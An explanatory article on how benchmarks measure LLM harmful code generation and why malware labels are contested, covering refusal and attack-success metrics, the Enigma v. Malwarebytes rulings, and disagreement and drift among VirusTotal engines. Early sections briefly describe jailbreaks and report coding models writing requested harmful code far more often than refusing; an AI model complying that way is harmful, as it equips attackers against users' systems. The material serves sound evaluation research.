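# Measuring harmful code generation when experts disagree about what is malware

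## What is being measured, and what counts as malware?

Large language models can write working software from a description in plain English, and some users ask for software that does harm. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. Researchers test how well this training works and usually report a single figure, either the share of malicious requests that a model refused or the share for which it wrote harmful code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) counts at least thirteen public collections of such requests since mid-2023, ranging from 100 requests to 12,662.

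Any figure for harmful code generation depends on earlier decisions about which requests are malicious and which code is harmful. Antivirus companies have made similar decisions about ordinary programs for decades, and they often disagree about the same file. People who label the output of AI models face the same problem, with some new complications.

### From request to reported rate

Some code is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A remote administration tool, for example, lets one person see the screen of a distant computer, move files on it and run commands. Both help desks and intruders use such tools every day.

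Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will write a harmful version. The evaluator drafts a request for a tool that the computer's owner will not notice, and labels the request malicious. The request then goes to the model, either as it stands or inside a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The model may refuse, write code, or write a warning and then the code anyway. A judge (a person, a classifier or a second language model) reads the answer and records whether it counts as harmful. After a few hundred rounds of this the evaluator reports an attack success rate, or ASR:

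ASR = answers that the judge marks as harmful ÷ malicious requests sent

A refusal rate has the same denominator, but its numerator is the number of refusals. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still not help. It may write a program that does not start, or a harmless program with a malicious-sounding name.

In this procedure, the request, the answer and the program that the answer would produce each need a label. If a quarter of the "malicious" requests are things a help desk could reasonably want, the evaluator counts a model's appropriate help with them as failures. The answer needs a label because somebody has to decide whether half a program with a warning attached is a refusal. The program needs its own because code can look like a working intrusion tool and do nothing, so a judge who only reads the answer has to guess what the program does.

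Models also treat a request for code, such as writing a remote administration tool, differently from a request for information, such as explaining how these tools work. Young and Moody report, from their own unpublished benchmark, that thirteen models specialised for coding refused nearly all harmful requests for information but complied much more often with matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. If a set of prompts mixes the two kinds of request, its refusal rate depends partly on the proportion of each.

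Testing whether ordinary generated code contains security bugs is different from testing whether a model will write malware, though both are often called "code security". In tests for bugs, the request is innocent, such as a login page for a remote administration tool that a company's own help desk will use. The evaluator checks the code for flaws and labels them by type, using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Young and Moody found that writers on the subject routinely conflate the two kinds of test. When they read candidate collections in full for their review, every disagreement they had was about which of the two a collection tested. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, since it could refuse every malicious request but still write insecure login pages, or write bug-free code and produce reliable malware when asked.

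### Definitions of malware

Malware is short for malicious software. The usual one-line definitions look similar but differ when people try to apply them. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, quoted two dictionaries. The Oxford English Dictionary defines malware as software "written with the intent of being disruptive or damaging" to a device or its user. Black's Law Dictionary defines it as software used to monitor or enter another person's system without authorisation, in order to impair or disable that system. Microsoft, which supplies antivirus software with Windows, defines it as "an application or code that compromises user security".

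The Oxford wording depends on what the author intended, the Black's wording on what somebody does with the program and why, and Microsoft's on the effect. If an intruder installs a legitimate remote administration tool on a stranger's computer, the tool is not malware under the Oxford wording, because its author meant no harm. Under the Black's wording, it is malware if the intruder wants to disable the machine but, read literally, not if he only wants to copy the owner's photographs. Microsoft's list of malware types includes the backdoor, which "gives malicious hackers remote access to and control of your device". With "technicians" in place of "malicious hackers", that would also describe a help-desk tool.

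Antivirus vendors have a category between malware and ordinary software for programs they think many users would rather not have. They call these potentially unwanted applications (PUAs) or potentially unwanted programs (PUPs). *Machine learning protection*, a help page from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, describes a PUA broadly, as software whose intent is "not unequivocally malicious".

Vendors classify the same kinds of software differently. Microsoft lists advertising software among potentially unwanted applications (PUAs), which it says "aren't considered malware". F-Secure also treats adware as potentially unwanted. But Enigma Software, the security company that brought the lawsuit behind the Ninth Circuit's ruling, listed adware as a kind of malware in its complaint, alongside ransomware. Hacking tools are harder to classify because penetration testers, whom owners hire to attack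 their own systems, need them for legitimate work. Microsoft counts a "hacktool" as malware, while F-Secure counts a "hack-tool" as potentially unwanted. A researcher who followed Microsoft's classification would therefore include such tools in a measure of malware, and one who followed F-Secure's would leave them out. F-Secure has another category for applications that introduce a security risk if somebody misuses them, and a remote administration tool would fit there.

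Some of Microsoft's rules make the label depend on things outside the file. Software for torrents (a way of sharing files between users' computers) and for mining cryptocurrency counts as a PUA only on business networks, so the same file can be a PUA in an office but not at home. Another PUA category, "poor industry reputation", covers programs that other trusted security companies already detect. This is a sensible way to protect customers, but it makes it harder to treat vendors' verdicts as independent votes, because Microsoft's verdict may be based on the others. Microsoft also reserves the right to change its classifications without notice.

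### What the experts are disagreeing about

Two analysts who disagree about a remote administration tool may have quite different quarrels.

Two analysts may disagree about what the code does. For example, one reports that the tool records keystrokes, while the other finds no such function, perhaps because it starts only when a command arrives from outside. This is a question of fact, and analysts can usually settle it by examining the code for longer or running it on an isolated machine.

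Experts may also agree on everything a program does and disagree about whether its behaviour counts as malicious. Suppose a remote-access tool shows no icon while somebody is connected. Microsoft's criteria for unwanted software include failing to "clearly indicate when the software is active", but an administrator managing a thousand office computers might find silent running convenient. Further analysis will not settle this disagreement, because both sides already know what the program does. They need a rule, and whoever writes it must choose which behaviour to count as malicious. A vote among more analysts only shows which rule is more popular.

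The remaining disagreement is over intent or authorisation. An employer might install a monitoring tool on its own laptops with the knowledge of its staff, while a jealous husband might install an identical file on his wife's laptop without her consent. The code may contain a hint, such as the address of the computer it reports to, but it doesn't show whether the person being monitored agreed to it.

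Permission is even harder to establish when the request goes to a language model. A user who writes that he is testing his employer's systems may be telling the truth, but the model has no contract to check. In a test collection, researchers wrote the requests, so there is no real user or employer and no fact about permission to discover. Whoever labels a request has to stipulate whether the user has permission.

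### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

American courts have been handling a dispute over such labels since 2016. Enigma Software Group, a Florida company, sold SpyHunter 4, which removed malware, and RegHunter 2, a privacy and clean-up program. Malwarebytes, a California company, sold a rival anti-malware product. For eight years, neither company's software flagged the other's. On 5 October 2016, Malwarebytes revised its criteria for potentially unwanted programs, and its software began quarantining both Enigma products and listing them as threats.

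Some of the criteria are not technical. Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* lists "predominantly negative feedback or ratings from the user community", along with exaggerated scan results that frighten people into buying. The company concedes on the same page that "sometimes we get it wrong". Malwarebytes said it flagged Enigma's programs because they were scareware that presented harmless files and browser cookies as problems. Enigma said its competitor was punishing it for suing a Malwarebytes affiliate, and it went to court within two days. That December, Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' product, and Malwarebytes' software then began blocking Enigma's web addresses as malicious.

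The trial court first dismissed the suit under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies that help users block material they consider objectionable. The Ninth Circuit revived it by two votes to one in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), holding that this protection does not cover blocking motivated by "anticompetitive animus". The judges mentioned as uncontroversial background that each security vendor "generates its own criteria" for what might threaten users. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes's appeal.

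The suit failed again in the trial court, this time because the judge considered "malicious" and "threat" to be opinions, which false advertising law does not cover. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit also reversed most of that decision, again by two votes to one. The majority held that a security company that calls a program "malicious" or a "threat" is telling its customers that the program is malware, and that whether it is malware is "largely a question of objective fact". It found the phrase "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be true or false. Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, saw "a spectrum of digital features with no verifiable line to cross" and pointed out that the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, has at least twenty definitions of "threat". He added that Malwarebytes' own user guide told customers that some of the items it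 listed as threats were not malicious.

The majority's definition of malware partly supports the dissent. The majority took the word to imply that whoever wrote the program intended it to break into other people's computers for a bad purpose. That is a matter of fact, which a court can investigate through emails and witnesses. An antivirus scanner has only the file and perhaps a record of what the file did when it ran. So even if there is a truth about intent, as the majority held, the person who applies the label may have no way to check it.

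The latest published ruling in the case, as of mid-2024, is the Northern District of California's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024), in which the trial judge refused a further motion to dismiss. Enigma had alleged that the labels appeared during a free trial, beside an "Upgrade Now" button, and the judge accepted that this could make them advertising. Enigma had also alleged hundreds of complaints from customers who took the labels to mean malware. The law professor Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, considered the free-trial point an edge case. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, was much harsher, and expects security vendors will now avoid flagging one another's products even when the flag is correct. Goldman is not neutral, having joined a brief on Malwarebytes' side, but if he is right, fear of lawsuits also affects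 which products get labelled as malware. In all these rulings, the courts decided only whether the suit could proceed, not whether SpyHunter was a threat.

### VirusTotal

Researchers who need labels for thousands of files cannot debate each one, so many use VirusTotal, an online service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus scanners, called engines, and returns each verdict separately. Each engine comes from one vendor, and their verdicts can differ. For a remote administration tool, some engines might report nothing, a few might report a trojan (malware disguised as something harmless), and others might report a potentially unwanted program. To get a single label from these verdicts, researchers commonly set a threshold, which is the number of engines that must flag a file before it counts as malicious.

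In *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*, the security analyst Abrams (2017) warned against reading too much into the list of verdicts. The engines are command-line versions that may lack the behavioural checks in the products customers install. Vendors choose how aggressive their engines are, and they can use VirusTotal to test new detection rules before release. Some vendors withhold detections because malware authors use scanning services to check whether anyone has noticed their work. A vendor's verdict on VirusTotal may therefore differ from what the vendor believes.

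Abrams's best example is a prank called rabbit.exe, which showed a message box and shouted something embarrassing through the speakers. Nine engines reported it as a form of Zusy, a name that vendors mostly give to password stealers and to programs that download other malware. Twelve reports contained the word "joke", and twenty engines found nothing. Some of the Zusy verdicts may be mistakes about what the program does, but much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a loud joke counts as malware. Abrams thinks it equally valid to flag the file or to leave it alone, though he notes that the prank was not so funny in a call centre with customers on the line. He says a competent tester would remove the file from the test set. That is fair when comparing products, but it means the test measures only how scanners perform on files whose classification is undisputed.

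### Counting errors and agreement

An evaluator scores an engine or a judge by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, the labels that the evaluator treats as correct. Nobody can directly observe whether a program is truly malware, so the ground truth is normally a reference label, which is the best label available and usually comes from experts. In an invented example, experts label 200 remote administration programs written by AI models, and a judge then labels the same 200.

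| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Judge: harmless | 10 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful programs that the judge marked as harmful, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless programs that the judge marked as harmful, 15 of 150, or 10%. Precision is the share of programs marked as harmful that were in fact harmful, 40 of 55, or 73%.

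Precision depends heavily on how common harmful programs are. Suppose only 10 of the 200 programs are harmful, and the judge's detection and false alarm rates are the same as before. The judge then catches 8 of the 10 and raises 19 false alarms among the other 190, so precision drops to 8 in 27, about 30%.

In the table the judge and the experts agree on 175 programs out of 200, or 87.5%. That sounds better than it is, since a judge who marked everything harmless without looking would agree with the experts 75% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

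κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge marks 27.5% of programs as harmful and the experts mark 25%. If their marks were independent, they would agree on 0.275 × 0.25 + 0.725 × 0.75 = 0.6125 of programs by chance. The observed agreement is 0.875, so kappa is (0.875 − 0.6125) ÷ (1 − 0.6125), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what a judge who never looked at the programs would score.

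Kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. Two analysts get the same 0.68 whether one of them keeps misreading the code or the two hold different views about silent running. A high value doesn't show that the labels are right either, because raters who share a mistaken rule will agree very well. Still, a reader needs at least kappa to know whether a second set of raters would have produced similar labels. Fleiss' kappa is the usual version for panels of more than two raters. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections came with such a statistic for its refusal labels.

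## How far do antivirus vendors disagree?

Agreement between antivirus vendors is easier to measure than agreement between people who label requests, because researchers can download millions of antivirus verdicts from VirusTotal. It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes, and how many matching verdicts were reached independently.

### Counting the splits

For their 2016 paper *On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions*, Hurier, Allix and colleagues collected reports from 66 antivirus engines on about two million Android apps. At least one engine flagged 689,209 of the apps. Some researchers would count all of these as malware, so the team compared them with two stricter sets. For the first, they used the criteria from an earlier detection study, keeping apps that at least two of ten popular engines flagged and dropping any that an engine called adware.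 This left 44,615 apps, about 6% of the larger set. The second was an existing collection of 1,248 malicious apps that researchers had verified by hand.

| | Any engine flags it | Two of ten engines, no adware | Verified by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 689,209 | 44,615 | 1,248 |
| Share that only one engine flags | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Average share of engines that flag an app | 9% | 36% | 48% |
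| Average overlap between two engines | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Overlap is the number of apps that both engines flagged, divided by the smaller of their two totals. This is a lenient measure, since an engine with only ten detections scores a perfect 1 if an engine with more detections flagged the same ten. Even so, the average in the largest set is only 0.32. The figure in the middle column is higher, at 0.75, but the recipe keeps only apps on which some popular engines already agree and may exclude the difficult cases.

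In the largest set, nearly a third of the apps were flagged by only one engine. That engine may have detected something before the others did, its flag may have been a mistake, or its vendor may define malware more broadly. The most common label in the set named a piece of adware, which Microsoft does not count as malware, so part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Definitions are less likely to explain disagreement about the hand-verified apps, yet on average only about half the engines flagged each one.

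Each of the 21 engines that flagged the most apps was the only one to flag an app in fewer than 16% of its detections. The engines with the highest shares of lone detections flagged relatively few apps.

A newer paper, *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, by Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, covers 635,000 samples that volunteers had submitted to a malware-sharing site by November 2023. For a third of the samples, fewer than 60% of the antivirus engines flagged the file. Among the twenty most common malware families (groups of programs that grew from the same source code), the median engine caught 72% of samples, and nine of 87 engines caught more than 95%. Detection rates varied widely between families. On average, 72% of engines flagged an Emotet sample, but only 39% flagged an sLoad sample, even though the collection held 21,000 sLoad samples.

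The number of engines that flag a sample varies even more in *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware drawn from experts' technical reports. More than 42 engines flagged each sample of the Cookiethief family, while some samples of the Gigabud family were not flagged by any engine.

Both collections contain only files that somebody considered malicious, though Haq and colleagues concede that a few of theirs may be benign. An engine that flagged every file would get a perfect score on them. Researchers also need to test engines on harmless programs to find out how often they flag those by mistake.

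### Engines on programs of known type

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) studied both agreement and accuracy in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. Their main dataset was 14,423 Windows programs first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, chosen because they were new and their verdicts could be followed from the start. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. The team had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days, except for 18 days lost to technical problems, and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

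Nobody knew which of these programs were really malicious, so the team also made smaller sets of files that they knew to be malicious or harmless. For the malicious files, they started with four known pieces of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. They then obfuscated them, which means rewriting a program so that it is hard to analyse but does the same thing. Two obfuscation tools each produced 60 new files, and the team ran every file on a virtual machine to confirm that it still did its damage. For the harmless files, they obfuscated a sorting program and a text editor to make 80 files, and built another 156 programs without obfuscation, mostly from open-source projects.

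At least 49 of the 65 engines flagged each of the four original pieces of ransomware before obfuscation. After obfuscation, between a fifth and a half of the engines caught less than half of the malware. By the last day of scanning, about 75% of engines caught nearly all the files from one obfuscation tool, but only about 25% did so for the other. Both tools started with the same ransomware, so the gap must come mainly from how they disguised it.

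The engines raised almost no false alarms on the ordinary harmless programs. About 75% of them raised at least one on the obfuscated harmless programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of those files. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these engines treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware, without analysing what the program does. Such an engine would catch all 120 ransomware files, but it would also flag an obfuscated text editor. A lack of false alarms doesn't prove careful analysis either, because some of the engines with none had also flagged none of the malware.

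It may be reasonable for an antivirus product to flag obfuscated files as suspicious, since it has to protect customers from unknown programs. But legitimate companies also obfuscate software to protect their copyright or sensitive functions such as payments. A researcher who uses the product's verdict as a label may only be recording that somebody obfuscated the file.

In these small tests, all 120 malicious files descend from four programs and the 80 obfuscated harmless ones descend from two, so an engine can get dozens right or wrong for the same reason. The exact percentages would probably change with other kinds of malware. The false alarms are still informative, because the team knew that a sorting program they had written was harmless.

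Some researchers try to avoid weak engines by trusting only reputable vendors. Zhu and colleagues identified nine such engines that earlier studies of Windows malware had chosen without clear criteria. Five of the nine (AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec) caught most of the ransomware but also flagged most of the obfuscated harmless files. Kaspersky, also among the nine, did well on both kinds of file, as did Jiangmin and Zillya, which none of those studies had listed. In this test, reputation did not predict which engines could tell obfuscated harmless files from ransomware, though it may still be a guide to other qualities, such as how steady an engine's verdicts are.

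### Six votes that may be worth one

Researchers who count how many engines flag a file usually give each engine an equal vote. To check whether the votes were independent, Zhu and colleagues compared the verdict histories of each pair of engines on every file in the main collection. They divided each history into weeks and recorded, for each week, how often the verdict changed in each direction and the longest unbroken runs of "malicious" and "benign". Two engines scored as similar if these weekly records matched, which required them to change their verdicts at about the same time and reach the same final verdict.

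At the strictest setting the team examined in detail, sixteen engines fell into five clusters. The largest held GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, a pair of these six engines had almost identical histories on 98% of the files. Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines formed a cluster of four, with almost identical histories on 97%. The remaining six engines formed three pairs with known business ties. For instance, ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and Avast and AVG had merged.

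Some of this agreement was easy, because half of the files had no flags from any engine on the first day. But at 98% agreement, two engines in the largest cluster differed on only about 276 files. Even if all of those were among the 7,197 files with a flag on the first day, the two engines would still have matched on 96% of the flagged files. When the team scanned 2,071 Android apps, the cluster mostly reappeared, though ESET-NOD32 was no longer in it.

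In an invented example, ten engines scan a remote administration tool and six flag it. Each engine flags 80% of malicious programs and 10% of harmless ones. Before the scan, the tool is equally likely to be malicious or harmless.

A flag is eight times as likely on a malicious program as on a harmless one (0.8 ÷ 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of malware by 8. When an engine finds nothing, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. If all ten engines work independently, the odds that the tool is malicious are:

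8⁶ × 0.22⁴ ≈ 640 to 1

Now suppose that the six engines that flagged the tool are one engine sold under six names. They will always give the same verdict, so five of the six flags add no information:

8 × 0.22⁴ ≈ 0.02, or about 50 to 1 *against*

The vote is six to four in both cases, but in the second the tool is almost certainly harmless. Engines in a real cluster are not perfect copies of each other, so the answer for a real file would lie between the two. Still, a researcher who requires flags from six engines could get all six from the largest cluster Zhu and colleagues found. They recommend giving such votes less weight because they are redundant.

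### Copying and other explanations

Rival antivirus companies produce the same verdicts partly because of ordinary business arrangements. According to a 2015 Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, security companies licensed one another's engines and swapped samples, which also let them borrow heavily from one another's work.

In 2010, Kaspersky publicly complained that antivirus vendors were copying each other's detections, and ran an experiment to show it. It made twenty harmless files, created false detections for ten of them, and sent all twenty to VirusTotal. Within ten days, it reported, up to fourteen other vendors were flagging files from those ten. Kaspersky (2015) described its target as vendors that block a file only because others do, without examining what the file does. The experiment is better evidence of copying than matching verdicts on real malware, because vendors can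 detect real malware independently, whereas these files were harmless. However, ESET's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) notes that several of the vendors flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one called them "suspicious" rather than malicious. ESET was a competitor of Kaspersky but said it was not one of the fourteen.

Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of influence between engines in their daily scans. For each pair, they counted how many of one engine's verdict changes the other matched within a week. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure often changed soon after many other engines had, while no engine led all the rest. The team warns that this need not be copying, since two vendors might use the same outside blacklist and one might update more slowly. Also, an engine that changes its verdicts constantly will often follow another by coincidence,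 and AegisLab and F-Secure changed theirs more than the other engines in the collection did.

The main challenge to copying as a full explanation comes from Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*. They had 25 million VirusTotal reports, with scans dated from 2006 to 2016. For each pair of 93 engines, they calculated the share of files on which the two gave the same verdict. They then tried to rebuild this table of agreement from simple components. Each component gives every engine a single weight, and to find how much agreement it accounts for between two engines, one multiplies their weights:

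agreement between engines i and j ≈ aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + cᵢcⱼ + …

Engines with high weights in the same component agree closely, as they would if they copied one another or shared an owner. The team kept adding components until the next one explained less than 0.1% of the table. The resulting sixteen components explained about 60% of it, and they concluded that direct links between engines, such as copying and licensing, cannot explain the other 40%.

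Copying may not account for all of that 60%, because engines can also agree by being independently right about the same malware. Suppose two vendors work in isolation and their engines catch 90% and 80% of the malware in a collection. If their misses are unrelated, they will both flag 72% of the files and both miss 2%, so they agree on 74%. The 72% is the product of one number for each engine, which is the form of a component in the method, so the explained agreement may include cases like this. The study also had only one scan of each file, so it could not show which engine changed first, as daily scans can.

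The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Zhu and colleagues identified particular groups of engines whose verdicts are nearly interchangeable, and some of these have known business ties. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas asked whether such ties explain agreement across the whole industry, and found that they explain only part of it. Neither study measured how much copying takes place.

The relationships between engines also change over time, so a list of related engines can go out of date. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas analysed the reports month by month and found that direct links explained a slowly growing share of agreement over the decade, perhaps because vendors were sharing more threat information. They also found sudden shifts across many engines in April and May 2011, and again from July 2014 into 2015, which they could not explain. They advise extra checks on any training data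 with labels from those periods.

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines antivirus engines' outputs into malware family names, treating matching outputs from related products as one vote. This is a sensible correction, but it can only remove duplicates from products known to be related, and the paper still describes some causes of correlation as poorly understood.

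### The same vendor on VirusTotal and on a desktop

One vendor can also give two verdicts on the same file, one from its engine on VirusTotal and another from the product its customers install. Abrams warned that the VirusTotal engine may lack some of the product's features. VirusTotal says that vendors "very often" configure their engines specially for the service, for example with stronger heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files) or detection rules still in testing.

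Zhu and colleagues installed 36 vendors' desktop products on separate virtual machines, disconnected them from the internet, and scanned the files whose contents they knew. On average, a vendor's desktop and VirusTotal verdicts differed on 25% of the files in one ransomware set and 29% in the other. They differed on 23% of the obfuscated harmless files and on none of the ordinary ones. The differences were most extreme for Qihoo-360, Tencent and ZoneAlarm, whose VirusTotal engines caught most of one ransomware set while their desktop products caught none of it.

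The VirusTotal versions were generally more aggressive than the desktop products. For 25 of the 36 vendors, the VirusTotal engine caught more of the malware, while for 26 the desktop product had higher precision. Some desktop products rely on the vendor's servers, so the team repeated the test with an internet connection. The results changed for 13 vendors, and the gap narrowed but did not disappear.

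Other comparisons found the opposite. According to Haq and colleagues, *A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* (Leka, Ntantogian and colleagues, 2022) found that desktop scanners did somewhat better than VirusTotal, but used a small number of samples. *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found that some vendors' own scanners caught more phishing sites than their VirusTotal versions did. Which version detects more seems to depend on what the engines are scanning and how the vendors have set them up. None of these studies supports assuming that a vendor's verdict on VirusTotal is the one its customers would get.

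### Scanners that look for different things

The newest large comparison covers skills, which are bundles of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an AI agent to do a task. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. The first was VirusTotal, with all its engines counted as one scanner. The second searched for risky patterns in code and text, and the third, Nvidia's SkillSpector, assessed each skill's instructions and the powers it requested. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged only 468 skills.

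The registry also gave each skill an overall verdict. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. SkillSpector flagged about three quarters of the 25,504 skills rated suspicious. A language model produced these verdicts after being given the scanners' results, so they are not an independent check on the scanners. But the pattern fits what each scanner inspects. VirusTotal's engines look mainly for malware in the bundled files, whereas a SkillSpector flag is a warning about risk, not a claim that the skill is malicious. A skill that lets an agent run commands on a remote computer might contain no malware and still deserve such a warning, so both scanners would be right if only SkillSpector flagged it.

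## Do labels settle, and how many vendors must agree?

An antivirus engine can change its verdict on a file that has not changed. Researchers call this label drift. Suppose two engines flag a remote administration tool on Monday and neither flags it on Thursday. A researcher who downloaded the VirusTotal report on Monday might label the tool malware, while one who downloaded it on Thursday would label it harmless. How much label drift affects a study depends on how often the engines change their verdicts and how many must flag a file before the researcher labels it malicious.

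### How often verdicts change

Zhu and colleagues measured drift closely by having VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows programs every day for over a year. They counted flips, which are changes in one engine's verdict on the same file between two consecutive scans, and found 2,571,809 of them among 342 million verdicts. An engine therefore repeated its verdict from one scan to the next more than 99% of the time. But 65 engines scanned each file, so the average file had a flip roughly every other day.

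About 68% of the flips belonged to brief reversals, in which an engine changed its verdict one day and changed it back the next. The team calls these hazards, a term from circuit design for a momentary glitch in a signal. With 0 for benign and 1 for malicious, a hazard looks like 010 or 101 over three days. More than nine in ten hazards lasted three days, but some kept alternating (01010, for example), and the longest lasted 19 days.

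Only 1,352 files (9%) had no flips, and every engine called those files benign throughout. If any engine flagged a file on the first day, at least one engine later changed its verdict on it. Of the files that no engine flagged on the first day, about four in five were flagged at some point during the year. Nearly half of all the files had fewer than about ten flips, but one had 1,054.

A few engines also produced a large share of the flips. AegisLab accounted for 14%, and AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE together accounted for more than a third. Avast-Mobile was the only engine that never flipped, but it labelled all the Windows programs benign, so its verdicts were no help in identifying malware.

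The team also ran a shorter, 46-day test on 2,071 Android apps. Hazards again made up most flips (61%), but different engines were responsible. Microsoft produced 41% of the Android flips, followed by Fortinet and Tencent. A researcher who used Windows programs to identify erratic engines would therefore exclude the wrong ones when labelling Android apps. In *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) released the year of daily verdicts and a tool for searching them, so other researchers can check such patterns.

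### Why verdicts change

VirusTotal's reports usually give each engine's version number and the date of its last update. Zhu and colleagues compared these details in the scans just before and after every flip.

| Difference between the two scans | Flips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The second scan used a more recently updated engine | 1,710,565 | 67% |
| The second scan used an older update, or a different version with the same date | 83,164 | 3% |
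| Same update date and same version | 380,807 | 15% |
| Date or version missing from the report | 397,273 | 15% |

The largest group of verdict changes comes from vendors updating their engines as they learn about new malware and correct false alarms. In most of these cases the update date changed but the version number did not, so a researcher who records only version numbers would miss most of the updates.

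The 3% arise because VirusTotal keeps copies of each engine on several machines, and the copies do not all update at the same time. A file may therefore go to an updated copy one day and an older copy the next. On day 175 of the study, CrowdStrike's engine briefly reversed its verdict on 3,739 files. For most of them, the engine's update date was in 2019 that day but in 2018 on the days before and after. The files had most likely reached a different copy of the engine. They had not changed, and CrowdStrike had probably not reconsidered them one by one.

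In another 15% of flips, the same version of an engine with the same update date gave two different verdicts on the same file. Zhu and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They could not investigate by running the vendors' desktop products, because those differ from the versions on VirusTotal. Repeating the query fixed very few of the flips.

The 67% figure may overstate how often vendors made a real decision about a file. The dates show only that an update happened between two scans, not that it caused the flip, and engines on VirusTotal update so often that even a random flip would frequently coincide with an update. The large number of hazards also suggests an overstatement, since a vendor that has just corrected a mistake would not normally undo the correction the next day.

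### Does waiting help?

Some researchers wait before collecting verdicts because they think vendors need time to examine a new file. In the papers that Zhu and colleagues reviewed, the waits ranged from ten days to more than two years. To test whether waiting helps, the team calculated the share of files that had settled by each day of the study. A file had settled if none of the 65 engines changed its verdict again before the scans ended.

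The share of files that had settled was 9.37% on the first day, made up of the 1,352 files that never flipped. It was still 9.37% on day 50 and had barely moved by day 175. It then doubled to about 20% overnight because CrowdStrike's glitch had passed. After that, it rose quickly only from around day 350, when little time was left for a verdict to change. If the team had kept scanning for another year, many of the files that settled late might not have counted as settled.

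This is a strict test, since one erratic engine out of 65 is enough to keep a file unsettled. When the team left out the 15 engines with the most flips, 43% of files were settled from the first day. With only the five steadiest engines, 88% were settled on the first day and 95% by day 77. But one of those five was Avast-Mobile, which labeled every file benign, so steadiness is a poor reason to choose an engine. Files settled about as slowly with the nine reputable engines from earlier studies as with the 35 steadiest engines, partly because F-Secure was among the nine.

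Waiting does give vendors time to detect new malware. The engines caught more of Zhu and colleagues' disguised ransomware on the last day of scanning than on the first, more than three months earlier. So waiting can produce a more complete set of flags, though some engines will keep changing their verdicts afterwards.

Over several years the number of flags can go down as well as up. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, present a collection of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. The apps come from AndroZoo, a research archive that records how many engines flagged each one. For the 369,906 apps they had labelled as malware, the team compared the archive's count with VirusTotal's current one. Their yearly figures add up as follows:

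| Change in number of flags | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More engines flag the app | 196,166 | 53% |
| Same number | 112,006 | 30% |
| Fewer engines flag the app | 58,749 | 16% |
| The app now counts as benign | 2,985 | 0.8% |

Complete reversals were rare overall but much more common in some years than in others. Of the malware from 2013, 91% had gained flags and only 0.05% now counted as benign. Of the malware from 2017, nearly half had lost flags, 24% had lost more than half of them, and 5% now counted as benign. An older label is therefore not necessarily more settled. Haque and colleagues recommend refreshing the counts regularly, which seems right for a collection that people will use for years. However, their comparison covers only apps that counted as malware at first. It leaves out apps that were clean at first and gained flags later, where Zhu and colleagues found many changes.

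Researchers also have to be careful with graphs of the average number of flags by file age. *From Attachments to SEO* (2023), a study of PDF files that lure people into clicking on links, contains such a graph. The study reports that two large groups of near-identical lures almost doubled the average for the whole collection. The researchers looked up each file only once, so the points at different ages come from different files. A change in the line could mean that engines changed their verdicts, or only that the mix of files was different.

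### How researchers turn votes into a label

Most researchers need one label per file, even when the engines disagree. Zhu and colleagues found 115 conference papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of these, 22 did not clearly explain how they had processed the verdicts. The other 93 usually set a threshold, *t*, for the number of engines that must flag a file.

| Method | Papers (of 93) |
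|---|---|
| One flag is enough (t = 1) | 50 |
| Two to four flags | 9 |
| Five or more flags | 15 |
| A percentage of engines | 8 |
| Only engines the researchers trusted | 10 |
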